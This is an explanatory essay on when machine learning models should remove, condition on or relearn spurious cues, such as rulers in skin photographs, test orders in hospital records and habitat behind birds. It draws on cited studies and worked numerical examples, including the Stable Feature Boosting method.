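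Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers to find out what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. Some papers gave more than one objection. They objected that the correlation would not generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was one a person would not use (53). Only 12 papers used the causal definition from statistics. The papers rarely specified the settings in which a correlation should hold. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so requiring one to generalise without specifying the settings would rule out every cue.

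### Remove, control or leave

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, argue for removing the cue in safety-critical uses such as medicine, where developers usually don't know how practice will differ at the hospitals that later adopt a model. Some training methods protect against differences up to a chosen size but guarantee nothing beyond it. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore want predictions that don't depend on any process that varies between sites, even if using it would raise accuracy at the original hospital.

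In their example, a model predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, and the records don't say who smokes. Aspirin use therefore predicts cancer, but how strongly depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. Aspirin also relieves chest pain, and it does so everywhere. Simply dropping every input with an unstable link to the target, a step in the earlier *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), would leave no inputs here, because the pain that patients report also depends on who takes aspirin. The newer method, graph surgery, scores cancer in proportion to

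*P*(cancer) × *P*(pain | cancer, aspirin).

This formula uses aspirin to interpret the pain, so a lack of pain is weaker evidence against cancer in someone who takes aspirin. It does not use aspirin as a sign that the patient smokes. The team has to know the causal structure well enough to draw it, and unrecorded variables can make the required quantities impossible to compute.

The same division applies to a ruler. It gives the same scale everywhere, but doctors' reasons for using one vary. Even under this strict position, a model may use the ruler's scale, as long as it does not treat the ruler's presence as evidence.

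Janouskova and colleagues prefer to keep the cue and control its influence. They object to researchers who dismiss frequent pairings of object and background as spurious, since the background can help identify an unclear object. It can also mislead, since a cheetah in fresh snow in South Africa could be mistaken for a snow leopard. Their method controls the cue's influence by combining predictions from the object and the whole image, while R-ClArC does so by correcting only some images. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, go further and relearn what the cue indicates in each new setting.

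Joshi and colleagues would let a model keep depending on some cues. They argue that the task requires using a word like "not", and that the fault lies in ignoring the rest of the sentence. They are responding to other researchers' suggestion that a prediction should never depend on any single feature. Petersen and colleagues take a similar view of medical imaging models whose activations reveal a patient's demographic group. If denser tissue makes a disease harder to see in one group, a model should be less confident about those patients. They recommend testing how well the model performs in each group instead of hiding the group from it.

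Much of the disagreement comes from choosing examples that differ in how stable the cue is. A prescribing habit can change within a month, but the word "not" will continue to reverse the meaning of sentences. How to handle a given cue depends on a few practical questions.

### Will the link hold where the model is used?

Doctors' choices about whom to examine are informative, but they can change. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients whose risk depended on a measurable predictor and a hidden factor. Doctors measured the predictor in about half of the patients, mostly those at higher risk. A model that used both the available measurements and whether each patient had been measured had an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had measurements for everyone. The first model did better because the doctors' choices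 also reflected the hidden factor.

Groenwold then applied the first model to patients whom doctors had measured at random, and its AUC fell to 0.541. The missing values themselves caused part of the drop, but the model also still predicted low risk for unmeasured patients.

Using the model can break the link between the cue and the outcome. Once doctors know that taking a measurement affects the prediction, they may change whom they measure. Groenwold considers this more likely with a printed score chart than with software whose inputs doctors never see. Similarly, if referring doctors learned that patients get faster appointments when a ruler is in the photograph, they might put one in every photograph.

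A policy change can have the same effect. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that treats an order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital starts ordering the test more often, the model gets worse.

A team can test for this weakness in advance. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) does so for a sepsis model, using data from 10,000 emergency patients. For a given subsample size, it estimates the model's accuracy on the subsample with the most harmful shift in test ordering. Smaller subsamples allow larger shifts, so the team can see how much ordering would have to change before accuracy became unacceptable. The method can't cover ordering practices that never occur in the data.

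### What the cue adds, and when it is available

A cue is worth keeping only if it improves predictions once the model has the core features. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) compares two models that warn of deterioration in hospital patients. One used age and five vital signs. Adding a yes-or-no entry for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.849 in the other. Such entries are common. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* reviewed 36 articles on the subject, 24 of which used the presence or pattern of measurements as a predictor.

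Whether to keep the cue can depend on the image, as it did for the blurred and sharp sparrows. A measured gain from the cue may also reflect poor training, if a better-trained network could have found the same information in the core features.

The cue must also be there when someone needs the prediction. A model that learns from complete intensive-care records can link turning off the ventilator with death, but by then the prediction is useless. Chest drains also usually appear too late, because they treat a collapsed lung that doctors have already found. Rulers will be missing from most skin photographs that patients take at home.

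### Is the model meant to check the judgement behind the cue?

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how much a model can learn from doctors' actions alone. They used 42.9 million hospital admissions and gave their networks demographic details, information available at admission and the first day's billing charges, which show the tests staff ordered but not the results. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full medical records. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay. The comparison is rough because the published model covered two hospitals and theirs covered 973.

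They conclude only that a model meant to guide doctors has to do better than this, not that such models are worthless. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that responds to the test order may still report a high risk.

Similarly, a skin model that responds to rulers can make a doctor count the same suspicion twice. In a hypothetical clinic, 5% of lesions are malignant and a worrying appearance multiplies the odds by 4, so the doctor puts the risk for a worrying lesion at 17%. The doctor therefore places a ruler beside it, and the model multiplies the odds by 4 because of the ruler. If the doctor treats the model's output as independent confirmation, the estimate rises to 46%, although nobody has learned anything new about the lesion.

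### What does each kind of error cost?

Suppose that keeping a cue catches 3 more cancers a year while its link to cancer holds, but misses 12 more a year if the link breaks. If these are the only effects, keeping the cue is worthwhile only when the link has more than an 80% chance of holding, since 3 × 0.8 = 12 × 0.2. A team that would notice the break within a month would miss about 1 more cancer instead of 12, so it could keep the cue even if the link were less likely to hold.

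Whether to keep a cue also depends on who bears the errors. When prescribing habits change, the errors in the aspirin example fall mainly on people who take aspirin. A moderation filter that uses identity words makes its errors mainly on comments about minorities, even if those words stay correlated with the label.

### Relearning the cue in a new setting

Eastwood and colleagues' method, Stable Feature Boosting, is for cues that remain informative but whose relationship to the label changes between settings. They call a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every setting. The network trains on data from several settings, such as different clinics, and splits its activations into a stable and an unstable part. One penalty encourages a classifier on the stable part to work equally well in every setting. Another encourages the two parts to be independent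 among examples with the same label. The researchers then calibrate the stable classifier.

In a new clinic, the method needs images but no diagnoses:

1. The stable classifier estimates each lesion's risk, and these estimates serve as rough labels. A lesion rated at 80% counts as 0.8 of a malignant lesion and 0.2 of a benign one.
2. The method estimates from these ratings how accurate the rough labels are for malignant lesions (ε₁) and benign ones (ε₀).
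3. A second classifier learns to predict the rough labels from the unstable cue alone. Call its prediction *r*.
4. A correction for errors in the rough labels turns *r* into an estimate of the true risk, *u* = (*r* + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).
5. The method combines *u* with the stable classifier's estimate, *s*, by the formula logit(*s*) + logit(*u*) − logit(*p*). Here *p* is the share of lesions that are malignant, and logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The result is the logit of the final risk.

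The second classifier has to learn from the cue alone. If it trained jointly with the stable classifier, it would learn nothing, because the stable classifier already predicts its own labels perfectly.

Suppose half of the lesions in the new clinic are malignant, and the stable classifier rates every lesion at either 80% or 20%. A malignant lesion gets the higher rating four times in five, so its average rough label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By symmetry, ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.68. If 90% of the lesions with rulers are malignant, their rough labels average 0.644. The correction gives (0.644 + 0.68 − 1)/0.36 = 0.9, the true rate. A lesion rated at 20% on appearance now has a risk of 69% if it has a ruler beside it. In a clinic where rulers mostly accompany benign lesions, a ruler would lower the risk under the same method.

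The cue can thus end up more accurate than the classifier that supplied its labels. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, any stable classifier better than chance is good enough to supply those labels, but a weak one needs more data. Its efficiency relative to true labels is ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, or 0.36 here, so it would need nearly three times as many images as training on true labels.

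### Why a suspicious doctor breaks the method

The proof assumes that the stable features and the cue are *conditionally independent* given the label within each setting. For rulers, this means that within both the malignant and the benign group, worse-looking lesions must not have rulers more often. The assumption fails when doctors use a ruler because a lesion looks bad.

Suppose the doctors in the new clinic judge only by appearance. They put a ruler beside 70% of the lesions that the stable classifier rates at 80%, and beside 30% of those it rates at 20%. The ruler then adds no information beyond the appearance. But the rough labels of the ruler images average 0.62, which the correction turns into 0.83. The method then combines this figure with the appearance as if it were separate evidence.

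| Lesion | True risk | Risk after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks malignant, ruler | 80% | 95% |
| Looks malignant, no ruler | 80% | 44% |
| Looks benign, ruler | 20% | 56% |
| Looks benign, no ruler | 20% | 5% |

The second row shows the dangerous case, in which a lesion that should worry the clinic drops below 50% only because it has no ruler. A team with some diagnosed lesions can check for this problem by comparing the stable ratings of malignant lesions with and without rulers.

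Eastwood and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, an unstable cue that adds information must be an effect of the label if no hidden factor influences several of the variables. A ruler is an effect of how the lesion looks to the doctor rather than of the label.

Stability can also fail. A lesion of a given appearance is less likely to be malignant in a screening clinic, where few patients have cancer, than in a hospital, so the rough labels would be too high from the start.

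### How well relearning worked

The table shows accuracy in per cent on a setting the networks had not seen in training. The IRM method trains for stability alone.

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Stable classifier only | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, assumption holds | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Synthetic, assumption fails | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Coloured digits | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
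| Objects in photographs | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Objects in art | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Objects in cartoons | 74.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Objects in sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| Tumours in tissue images | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

In the synthetic tests, the stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. The unstable cue agreed with the label in most training examples but in only 10% of test examples. A model that relied on the cue therefore failed, while one that had learned to reverse it could reach 90% accuracy. Relearning how to use the cue came close to that accuracy without test labels.

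For the digits, colour was the unstable cue, and Eastwood and colleagues varied how strongly it predicted the label in the test images. When colour was uninformative, relearning scored 69.2% and IRM scored 69.9%, so trying to use colour lowered accuracy only slightly. In a separate comparison, the correction in step 4 raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.4%. Repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new rough labels also helped. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose their training settings using labelled images from the test setting, as is usual for this benchmark.

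The gains over the stable classifier alone were about 2 to 3 points on real images and half a point on tumour images. Ordinary training already matched IRM on the tumour images, so there was no harmful instability to correct.

The second synthetic test is encouraging because the stable feature directly influenced the cue, which violates the assumption. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in that test. They also argue, without a full proof, that the correction usually helps even when the assumption fails. But that argument covers only the classifier built on the cue. In the ruler example, this classifier is on the correct side of 50% whether or not a ruler is present, and the harm comes from combining it with the appearance.

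### Three cases

Instead of just deleting a cue, a team can condition on it (let the prediction depend on it) or replace it with the measurement it stands for.

| Case | Remove the cue | Condition on the cue | Replace the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler in a triage tool | Loses the doctor's suspicion and the scale | Keeps both until habits change | Doctor's rating of concern, and diameter |
| Ruler in a second-opinion tool | Keeps the opinion independent but loses the scale | Counts the doctor's suspicion twice | Diameter alone |
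| Habitat at the edge of a species' range | Loses help with unclear pictures | Misidentifies animals in unexpected places | Location and recent local sightings |

A triage tool sorts referrals so that specialists see the most urgent lesions first. It isn't meant as a check on the referring doctor, so it can use the doctor's suspicion as evidence. But a ruler in the photo is a poor record of suspicion, because some doctors include one every time. It is better to have doctors rate their concern and enter the lesion's diameter on the referral form. Doctors may exaggerate their concern to get patients seen sooner, so the team should keep comparing the ratings with biopsy results. If the form can't be changed, the tool can condition on the ruler, provided that the team uses diagnosed cases to estimate the ruler's predictive value separately for each clinic and monitors how often rulers appear.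 Stable Feature Boosting would be a bad choice here, for the reason given in the table of relearned risks.

A second-opinion tool should not use the ruler's presence as a sign of suspicion, however reliable the link is. High accuracy would be misleading if it came from repeating the first doctor's view. The scale it provides is still legitimate signal, so the clinic should measure every lesion, not only the worrying ones, and give the tool the diameter as a number. If nobody can take the measurements, removing the ruler is the safer choice, though the tool will lose some accuracy on lesions whose size matters.

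Habitat is harder to judge, because its link to a species may be strong in most of the species' range and misleading at the edge. Suppose a bird's body favours a marsh species over a dry-land species by 20 to 1, but the photograph shows dry scrub. In the training photographs, scrub was 30 times as likely behind the dry-land species, and using that ratio lowers the probability of the marsh species to 40%. But at the edge of its range, the marsh species has begun to live in scrub, which is now only 3 times as likely behind the dry-land species. The correct probability there is 87%. A model that ignored the background would give 95%, so removing the cue is much better here than using the training ratio.

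Relearning works better for habitat than for rulers, because the scenery doesn't usually depend on how typical a bird looks for its species. But the species may be rare at the edge of its range, which makes the rough labels too high and leaves few pictures to learn from. Location and recent sightings are a better replacement, because ecologists can update them as the range changes.

If the survey's purpose is to discover such changes, relying on even an up-to-date record of sightings can make the model miss the most interesting birds. The team should keep the predictions based on the bird's body and on location separate, and have an expert look at the photographs where they disagree. Similarly, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that someone should look again when a model that learns from doctors' actions rates a patient as low-risk but a model that reads the scan does not.
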